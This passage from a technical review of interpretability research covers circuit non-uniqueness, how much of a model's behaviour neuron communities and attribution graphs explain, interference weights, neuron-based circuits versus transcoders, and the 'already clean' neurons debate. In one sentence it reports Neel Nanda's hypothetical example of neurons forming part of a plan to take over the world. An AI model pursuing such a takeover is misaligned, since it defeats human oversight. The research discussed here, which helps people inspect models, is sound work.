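Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis while keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (again the "Mary" task) fixed. He asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible explanations under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. He combined different search objectives, types of ablation, corrupted prompts, metrics, thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds, taking every option from a published implementation.

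Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule then classified each circuit by where in the model it lay and how many components it used. The most common class, at 41%, had many components, mainly in early layers, and the next, at 28%, had a few components, mainly in late layers. Two randomly chosen circuits fell into different classes 73% of the time. Using the same metric throughout reduced this only to 59%.

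Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The 27% rate is far below 73%, but it is a serious problem for an audit.

Differences in size also distort the overlap. The median pair shared only 4% of its edges, but the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Mahale's counts of circuits at each size imply that in about 47% of pairs, the smaller circuit had at most 4% as many edges as the larger. Those pairs couldn't have overlapped by more than 4% even if one circuit had contained the other.

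### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale presents his results as an answer to phantom specialization. If all his circuits were versions of one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but he found that they don't.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Token frequency and repeated searches | The method of analysis |
| Models and main task | Five Pythia models, copying | GPT-2 small, the "Mary" task |
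| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's, above 70M | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Main test of function | Does a circuit work on other circuits' prompts? | Are two circuits right on the same prompts? |
| Result | Mostly yes | Barely more often than by chance |

Mahale measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits are each right on 80% of prompts. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it is 0 if they agree on 68% of prompts and 0.5 if they agree on 84%. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015.

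Some of those circuits may not perform the task at all. A third of them have just 10 edges, and accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes. If a circuit only has to prefer the right name to the wrong one, 51% is about chance, and circuits that perform at chance are not evidence about whether faithful circuits are interchangeable. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including those where accuracy approached 95%, so the result does not depend only on the weak circuits.

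The copying study's results may agree with Mahale on this point. In the four larger models, pairs of the study's circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. But the circuits were 88–96% accurate on average, so they would agree on 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Although the circuits work on each other's prompts, these figures don't show that they fail on the same ones.

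Unrelated errors do not prove that circuits use different algorithms either. Two copies of the counting pair with different random faults would fail on different inputs but still count in the same way. The studies' measurements therefore conflict less than their interpretations do. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare circuits that all perform the same task well and intervene on their intermediate steps.

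### Redundant and backup components

A model can also have several circuits because it does the same job in more than one place. In the example network, both pairs are active at once, and a search that removes one neuron at a time will return only one of them. If the search starts with the counting pair, it can remove both neurons without causing an error, but the network then needs the difference pair, so the search returns that pair. Starting with the difference pair returns the counting pair instead.

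The order of removal matters in GPT-2 too. ACDC, the method that removes edges one by one, has to visit the attention heads in some order. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order within each layer, the resulting circuits for the "Mary" task had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

Backup components are a different kind of redundancy, because they do little until something else stops working. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes heads in GPT-2 that help to produce the right name mainly after researchers ablate the heads that normally do so. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. Researchers can leave backup heads out of the circuit if they want to explain how the model normally finds the name, but they have to include them if they want to explain how to stop the model from finding it.

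Chen and colleagues say that backups can't explain their results, because their circuits are all active during normal operation. But they tested each circuit with everything else set to zero, which gives its components inputs they would never receive in the intact model. A circuit that works alone under these conditions may not be a separate pathway in normal use. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious about their own circuits. They show that searches are unstable and that several small circuits can do the same job, but they say that only ablating several circuits could show whether the model has independent pathways.

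### What non-uniqueness means for explanations

The argument that non-uniqueness makes circuits unreliable is that anyone who uses a circuit to predict or change a model needs it to reflect the model, not the analyst's settings. If several circuits pass the accepted tests, the tests do not determine which one an analyst reports, and the choice can matter in practice. For example, an engineer who knew only about the counting pair would expect the network to fail if that pair were removed, but the difference pair would still give the right answers.

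The usual reply is that a class of equivalent circuits is itself a finding. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits they found as meaningful and causally relevant, but as some of many ways to perform the task. In the example network, either pair is enough to produce the behaviour, and stopping it requires disabling both. A good explanation would include both facts, which together predict more than a description of either pair alone. Similarly, for the three edges in GPT-2, knowing that the model can lose any one of them but not two is more useful than having a list of "essential" edges.

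This reply works only if researchers know enough about the class. They can list every circuit in a tiny network, but in a language model they see only those their searches find. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, keeping the edges that appear in most of them, and testing each circuit on the other conditions' prompts. That should remove much of the noise when the circuits share a core.

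Voting can fail when the model has separate pathways. If half the searches return the counting pair and half return the difference pair, no neuron appears in more than half of the results, and a majority vote discards both pairs. Researchers would then have to group the circuits before combining them, and test whether disabling one group leaves the other working.

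## How much of a model's behaviour circuits explain

Even an undisputed circuit for one behaviour may explain very little of the model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, report that six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are mostly responsible for the model following "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Coverage can mean at least four things, and this circuit has high coverage in only one of those senses.

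| Meaning of coverage | Value for the "an" circuit |
|---|---|
| Share of a behaviour's inputs on which the circuit holds | Most prompts that end in "an" |
| Share of all prompts that have any useful circuit | About 0.2% from this circuit |
| Share of the computation on one prompt | Part of the work of 6 of the 32 layers, at one token |
| Share of the model's weights | The weights of 6 out of about 459,000 MLP neurons |

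Researchers could have a useful circuit for every prompt but none that holds across a behaviour, if each circuit were useful on only one prompt.

### The success rate of attribution graphs

The best-known estimate comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who wrote in March 2025 that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They said this share was hard to quantify precisely, and they chose both the prompts and the standard for "satisfying" themselves. They took their published cases from the successes and called those cases a biased sample.

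"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that even its successful case studies captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph shows latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which then promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step is real. But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to "Austin", which suggests that Haiku also uses a shortcut. Almost every prompt they studied had several such parallel paths, so a diagram of one path can be correct and still omit much of what produced the answer.

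Some omissions matter less than others. In graphs for addition problems, many latents indicate only that the text is about numbers, and many others make any number more likely as the next token. Haiku needs them, but they don't explain how it gets the particular sum. A score that counted all active latents equally would therefore undervalue a graph that showed how Haiku adds but left out these latents, and overvalue a graph like the one for the question about the Second World War, which left out how Haiku recognised 1945 as the right answer.

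### Searching for recurring groups of neurons

When researchers choose the prompts, they find only behaviours they thought to look for. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, instead took ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and searched for groups of neurons that were repeatedly important together.

On each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by

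score = |h × ∂log p/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation at the last token and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. If h is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the score is 0.6, which estimates how much log p would change if h became zero. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

A check of the score used arithmetic prompts, for which earlier work had identified the neurons in one layer that do the adding. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

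The researchers next linked neurons that scored highly on the same prompts. Raw counts would be misleading, because two neurons that often score highly will often do so together by chance. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 1% of prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 1,000 of the ten million prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they actually appear together on 2,000, the excess is about 32 standard deviations. The researchers used this number, the z-score, as the strength of the link and ignored links with a z-score below 8.

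They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the neurons into communities, which are groups with strong links between their members. Roughly speaking, the average z-score over all pairs in a community, counting missing links as zero, must exceed a resolution setting. No single setting suits every mechanism, so they used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which had made the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and discarded communities with more than 128 neurons.

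To find out whether the communities matter to the model, they set neurons to zero at the last token of new prompts. They did this in all of a community's layers or in some of them. A community explains a prompt, in their sense, if it meets three conditions in the same set of layers:

- Removing the community changes the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, also changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
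- Keeping only the community and the always-on neurons changes the prediction by at most 0.2.

If a model is certain of a token, lowering its probability to 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.7, and lowering it to 0.82 gives 0.2. Researchers test removing whole layers because some layers hardly affect the prediction on a given prompt. In such layers, keeping any few neurons would preserve the prediction.

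### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The six neurons in the "an" community lie in six different layers, which have 86,016 MLP neurons in total. The community met all three conditions on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article "an", so it rarely matters elsewhere. To measure how often it matters after "an", Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 prompts that end in "an", whether or not the community had met the conditions on them.

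| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six in the community | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions. For "Diagnostic services play an", Llama's top prediction was "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction was "crucial".

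Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing almost everything in their layers, possibly because other neurons in those layers promote words such as "crucial", which fit the meaning but not the article "an", and the six normally outweigh them. The community makes little difference on some prompts. For instance, after "to give you an", Llama predicts "example" with or without it.

The researchers also tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They kept the always-on neurons in those layers and removed the rest. With none of the six, the average divergence was 4.56. The strongest neuron alone reduced it to 0.68, and all six reduced it to 0.06. But leaving out any one of the six, even the strongest, raised it to at most 0.07. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, as with the three edges in GPT-2. Other communities can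 lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The "an" circuit explains why Llama doesn't write "crucial", but not why it writes "essential" rather than "important", which also starts with a vowel. That choice must depend largely on the attention heads and the other MLP blocks, which the researchers left intact.

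### What the 10.3% figure means

The search found thousands of communities. On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community explained at least one layer. A single community explained at least four layers on 8.7% of the prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of the prompts.

"Explained" here means that a small group of neurons can replace nearly all the neurons in the tested MLP blocks at the last token. The attention heads, the other MLP blocks and all the processing of earlier tokens run as usual, so the result doesn't mean that a tenth of Llama's behaviour is now understood. Even when a community explains 12 layers, the explanation leaves out the MLP blocks of the other 20. The tests also don't show how the neurons in a group work together, or whether a description of what they do is correct.

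Some of the 10.3% may be due to strong individual neurons. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within the same layer, so that each community kept its size and layers. The shuffled communities still explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. A shuffled community could explain a prompt if it happened to contain a neuron that was sufficient on its own.

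The shuffled test also controls for communities that pass by chance. The researchers test every unbroken run in a community's list of layers, so a community with ten layers has 55 chances to pass on each prompt. Shuffled communities have just as many chances, so the difference of seven percentage points is good evidence that the groupings are meaningful.

Most of the explained predictions are fairly simple. The researchers had an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, sort 5,281 communities from one resolution setting by what they seemed to do.

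| Type of behaviour | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a word from its first part | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of one topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

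Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, copying from the prompt and recalling facts, makes up 2.9% of the explained prompts in the table. This resolution setting explained only 5.7% of all prompts, so the category accounts for fewer than two prompts in every thousand. The researchers point out that the labels may be inaccurate, but the table gives no reason to think that the method has explained much of what makes Llama useful. The proportions would change with other text, because Wikipedia pages contain many fixed phrases and few requests for help.

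### Whether the method or the model limits coverage

Small groups of neurons could explain more than the 10.3% measured, because coverage depended heavily on how the researchers scored the neurons. In the smaller experiment, it fell from 9.9% to 2.7% when they ranked neurons by activation alone, without the derivative. In the main experiment, pooling the six resolution settings raised coverage from 5.7% to 10.3%, but adding eight more settings raised it only to 10.4%, so further gains would have to come from other parts of the method.

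The search covers only the last token, so it can't connect neurons that work at different positions. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the two numbers at their own positions, while others do the addition at the end. The search also assigns each neuron to only one community at each resolution, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. It leaves out the last two layers, and it can miss a behaviour that appears in too few prompts to produce strong links.

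The thresholds impose another limit. If researchers remove each tested set of layers in turn and Llama's prediction never changes by 0.7 or more, they count the prompt as unexplained, even if the computation is simple.

Part of the gap may remain even with a better search, because the model may spread some computations over thousands of neurons, leaving no small group to find. Shilov and colleagues can't yet tell how many of the unexplained prompts this applies to. One way to estimate how many groups the search misses would be to run it on a model built with known groups and count how many it finds.

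An earlier pipeline, from the paper that introduced sparse feature circuits, worked in the opposite order. It first grouped pieces of text on which Pythia-70M had similar activations or gradients, then found a circuit of latents for each group. It produced thousands of circuits, also without anyone choosing the behaviours in advance.

Starting with groups of texts is risky because similar texts can involve different mechanisms. In one group, the circuit showed two ways of predicting "to". One latent responded to words that can take an infinitive, and another to the objects of verbs or prepositions. Starting with neurons avoids this problem, but a community is only a set of neurons, whereas a circuit also shows how its parts connect. The earlier team called evaluating its text groups and circuits an open problem, so there is no coverage figure comparable to the 10.3%.

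### From single prompts to the whole model

A collection of circuits covers only the behaviours that researchers or their searches have found. A more ambitious approach is to read the connections between latents directly from the weights, which are the same for every input. Each connection is a dot product, as in the Polish surnames example. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a separate number.

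Superposition makes virtual weights hard to interpret. In the earlier pentagon example, five features share two dimensions. If the model only has to pass each feature on to a matching feature in the next layer, it needs five connections with a weight of 1, and the other 20 should be zero. But if both layers use the same five directions, only ten numbers determine all 25 connections. Each feature is then connected to its match with a weight of 1, to two other features with a weight of 0.31, and to the remaining two with a weight of −0.81.

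Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such unwanted connections interference weights in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. These connections are useless or harmful to the model, and they appear even if researchers have found exactly the right features. The three researchers suspect that interference may be "the fundamental bottleneck" in analysing whole models. Anthropic studied one prompt at a time mainly to avoid interference. On a single prompt, most latents are inactive, so most of the unwanted connections have no effect.

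Discarding small weights doesn't reliably separate useful weights from interference. In the pentagon, the unwanted weight of −0.81 is nearly as large in magnitude as the useful weight of 1. Useful and interference weights also overlapped in size in one of the toy models that Olah and colleagues trained. Between two toy models trained with different seeds, the useful weights were more similar than the interference weights, but making this comparison for a large language model would require training the whole model twice.

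Direct evidence later came from a very small trained language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP block with a transcoder. They then calculated all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, between its tokens, positions, latents and output logits.

The researchers measured each of these weights' effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the loss, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

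In one example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse, though usually by very little, because other parts of the model outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list, and "E" came second, after "T".

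Removing the 70% of virtual weights ranked least effective raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% still amounted to about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the connections, roughly the original number of parameters, made the model perform much worse.

Better filtering might not help much. Measuring how much every virtual weight helps would have taken too much computation even in this tiny model, so Turner and colleagues used a random sample to estimate that nearly half help at least slightly. Keeping the most helpful 2.4% would preserve about 90% of the total benefit, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million weights. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could have a different effect.

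Anthropic's researchers have had more success with narrow subjects. In their 18-layer model, they studied only the 2,931 latents that were prominent in two-digit addition and could make sense of most of the connections. For example, a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feeds into latents for sums that end in 5. This works because addition involves few latents and researchers can test every pair of numbers.

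Turner and colleagues think the main obstacle is the choice of units, because a model that needs many connections between one set of units may need far fewer between another set. For example, one connection between parts of speech could replace thousands between individual words. Other researchers use training to make the connections sparse. Some train transcoders in which each latent can depend on only a few earlier ones, and others train language models in which most weights are zero.

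## Neurons, weights and sparsely trained models as alternatives

Error terms, absorbed latents, and latents that change with the random seed all come from using sparse dictionaries. A model's own neurons don't have these problems, since they are part of the model and need no extra training. Researchers turned away from neurons because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things and circuits built from them were far too large. Work from 2026 weakens both reasons, mainly for the later layers of a model. Other researchers decompose the weights instead, or train models to be sparse from the start.

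### Circuits built from neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, attributes the large size of earlier neuron circuits to how researchers built them. Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as "neurons", though these have no nonlinearity of their own. Using the hidden neurons inside the block instead made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

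The method of estimating each unit's effect caused the rest of the gap between neurons and SAEs. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes in this experiment and can be noisy in deep models. The team switched to RelP, which takes a single gradient through a simplified copy of the model. The copy keeps attention patterns, normalisation factors and the slopes of the nonlinear functions fixed for each prompt, much like the local replacement model behind an attribution graph.

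RelP also avoids double counting. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream, the gate and the up reading, with the gate first passed through a nonlinear function. If the gate is 3 after that function and the up reading is 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its ordinary gradient credits 6 to each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both credits, so they add up to the activation.

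Arora and colleagues tested the method on Marks and colleagues' subject–verb agreement sentences. They used 300 sentence pairs per template to select neurons and 40 others to test them, replacing the activations of all other neurons with their averages. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, so the neuron circuits were as sparse as the SAE circuits and needed no error terms.

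The circuit needed far more connections than neurons. The researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to get above 80% faithfulness. A person can read a list of 200 neurons but not a diagram with 100,000 arrows, even for a behaviour as simple as choosing between "is" and "are".

They also repeated the Dallas question from the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups of latents in Haiku. Changing the strength of five of the six groups altered Llama's answer in the expected way. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the state the top answer instead of its capital.

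This is good evidence that a few neurons can carry an intermediate step, though the groups' names don't fit every neuron in them. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". The other 234 neurons don't appear in the diagram. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

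### Transcoder latents that copy single neurons

Neurons may do as well as a learned dictionary partly because much of the dictionary consists of copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for these copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To compare a latent with a neuron, the researchers needed to know which direction the neuron responds to, but a gated neuron has two such directions. With a gate of 3, its activation is about 6 if the up reading is 2 and about −6 if the up reading is −2. An input along the sum of the two reading directions can therefore make the activation strongly positive, and one along their difference can make it strongly negative. For this reason, they treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

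A latent counts as a copy of a neuron if its encoder direction matches one of the neuron's two input directions and its decoder direction matches the neuron's output direction, each with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder. Random directions in Gemma-3-4B's residual stream almost never have a cosine similarity above 0.1, so matches this close are very unlikely to occur by chance.

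In the late layers of the Gemma models, copies made up 6% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. They accounted for a much larger share of all latent activations, 58% and 83%, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as other latents. For every transcoder but one, they also made up at least 40% of the attribution-graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

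Some previously studied latents have counterparts among the neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, seven of eight latents that track position within a line of text closely followed a single neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the latents that copy the 28 known addition neurons cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### What the other latents contribute

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the latents that don't copy neurons add little that the model uses. Their evidence comes from replacing the MLP block, retraining transcoders with another seed, and comparing derivatives.

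The replacement test kept only the most active neurons of each MLP block. This did badly at first, with an FVU above 1. Training one linear map to correct the pruned output brought the KL divergence from the original model's predictions below that of the transcoders, but the FVU stayed much higher than theirs.

A lower KL can go with a higher FVU if much of the variance doesn't affect later layers. Suppose an MLP output has a variance of 90 along a direction that doesn't affect later layers, and 10 along one that determines the next token. A transcoder that misses 10% of the variance along the first and 50% along the second has an error of 9 + 5 = 14, or an FVU of 0.14. Pruned neurons that miss 50% along the first and 10% along the second have an error of 45 + 1 = 46, or an FVU of 0.46, but they keep more of the variance that determines the prediction.

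The researchers conclude that transcoders use some of their latents to represent structure that is irrelevant to behaviour. That may be right, but they trained the linear map partly on the KL divergence itself. A transcoder trained only on reconstruction lacks this advantage, so the comparison favours the neurons.

For the seed test, the researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma-3-4B. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units when each sign counts separately.

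| Latents in the dictionary | Latents that recur with another seed | Recurring latents that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, more than three quarters of the recurring latents are copies of neurons. Making the dictionary about thirty times wider only doubles the number of recurring latents. But the number that don't match a neuron rises from 2,200 to 11,500, so the wider dictionary seems to find something repeatable beyond the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report a substantial number of such latents in JumpReLU transcoders and haven't yet worked out what they are.

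Copies also accounted for a smaller share of activations in these TopK transcoders, at 13–25%. That share therefore depends on the transcoder's training as well as on the model.

The derivative test compares the Jacobian of the MLP block with that of the transcoder. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3. It was about the same with only the latents that copy neurons, and about 0.05 with only the other latents. The copies therefore account for nearly all of the agreement, but this is weaker evidence against the other latents than it seems. An MLP block's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a neuron automatically matches one of the terms. Even a correct latent would match poorly if its feature were spread over many neurons, for the reason Olah gave.

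Different dictionaries can score almost equally well on the training objective, so we can't use it to determine which one contains the model's features. In TopK transcoders, the latents that don't match neurons tend to stay near their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48. When the encoder was started from neuron directions instead, 92% of the latents still had an encoder direction close to a neuron's after training, up from 11%, using the looser threshold of 0.5. Reconstruction was only slightly worse.

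### What neurons miss

The case for neurons is much weaker in early layers. In Gemma-3-4B, the share of transcoder activations that come from copied neurons rises from almost nothing in the first layers to more than half around the middle layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

Attribution graphs built from neurons can also have lower replacement scores than those built from transcoders. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the typical range, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but the researchers' own variant of the TopK transcoder did not.

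Neurons also have trouble with specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the single unit that best detected each one. The chosen neurons had an average detection score of 0.988, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. However, the text that activated them most strongly almost never contained the right phrase, while for transcoders it did 76% of the time. A high detection score was therefore little evidence of what a neuron responds to most.

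When Gemma-3-4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active, and all three also respond to other things. Transcoder latents at the same place mix two to four neurons and respond only to "red". On the texts where such a latent fires, its neurons' activations form a group clearly separate from their activations in other uses. This suggests that some neurons are polysemantic and that a transcoder can sometimes separate their meanings.

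Transcoders may be less necessary for mixture-of-experts models. These models divide each MLP block into many small blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This gives them many more neurons. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons found the right phrase in 20% of cases, still far below 76%. Even so, Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on these models in practice, because a dictionary several times as wide as all the experts together would be enormous.

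### The dispute over "already clean" networks

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes a much broader claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He argues that most neurons have one central meaning and that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length on his blog, thezvi.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops during training, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Recursive generalisation combines related features because the model treats them as similar, whereas superposition would combine unrelated features because they rarely occur together.

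Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model that Google released in 2014. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now says it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

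These extra cases matter because the older description, "cats or cars", wouldn't predict them, but they don't make it false. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of neuron poles in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A pole is one side of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's division of each neuron into two units. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

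He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. His 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The 90% comes from a different model and counts poles rather than whole neurons. Even for GPT-2 XL, the tools have changed, and the standard may have too. Sampling error matters much less. With 500 neurons, it makes the 70% figure uncertain by only about four percentage points either way.

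Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the definition matters, because two related meanings can play different parts in a computation. Its history may explain why the letters and the phrase share a neuron. But a researcher can't tell from the neuron's activation alone which of them the text contains, and a circuit diagram would need to show this.

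A loose definition also makes the theory hard to test, because people can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata describes one neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded text in web addresses, and to some Bengali. The strings encoded words containing "pr", and the Bengali translated to such words. The encoded strings are convincing because the connection is exact and nobody would have guessed it from looking at them, but many connections will be vaguer. A good control would be to mix texts from two randomly chosen neurons, present them as one neuron's, and see how often the auditor still finds one main job.

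The result may also depend on how strong the audited activations are. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their highest activations, but clearly harder across their whole activation range. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

### Why a labelled neuron is not an explained computation

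Nanda also worries that explanations of individual neurons could be incomplete. In his deliberately odd example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Even accurate labels for each neuron wouldn't show what the combination does.

The counting pair, which answers "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows this in miniature:

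ReLU(A + B) − 2 × ReLU(A + B − 1)

Correct labels for the circuit's two neurons are "A or B" and "A and B", but these labels don't determine what the circuit computes, because they leave out the connection weights. If the weight of −2 were −1, both neurons would respond to the same inputs as before and keep the same labels. But the circuit would output 1 when both inputs are 1, so it would compute "at least one" instead of "exactly one".

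Interventions on groups of neurons supply some of the missing information. In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons from a "Lion King" group changed the answer to "Simba" and reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found with smaller models that a successful test with a random control can still be misleading. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities and picked 12 neurons with large effects. Setting them to zero lowered the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons also worked the same way on new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a circuit for capitals.

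But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The values hardly differed between questions, so the neurons probably supply a constant signal that the answer depends on, not information about Paris or Stockholm. Setting the neurons to zero breaks the answer in the same way as removing the background signal did in the earlier ablation example.

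Yavuz then tested two-step questions like the Lion King riddle on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. This made the model prefer the simpler question's answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

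He also tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, and the other two models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. A demonstration with 18 neurons therefore doesn't show that the model needs all 18, or that they form one unit.

Cammarata's demonstration also doesn't show that the 18 neurons contain the intermediate answer. When Yavuz copied in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the correct answer's lead still fell by about 85–90% on average, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the correct answer. Copying from the matching question had a more specific effect as well, raising the intermediate answer's score. Yavuz used small models and didn't test Cammarata's neurons, so his results show a possible weakness in this kind of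 demonstration but don't establish that Cammarata's is wrong.

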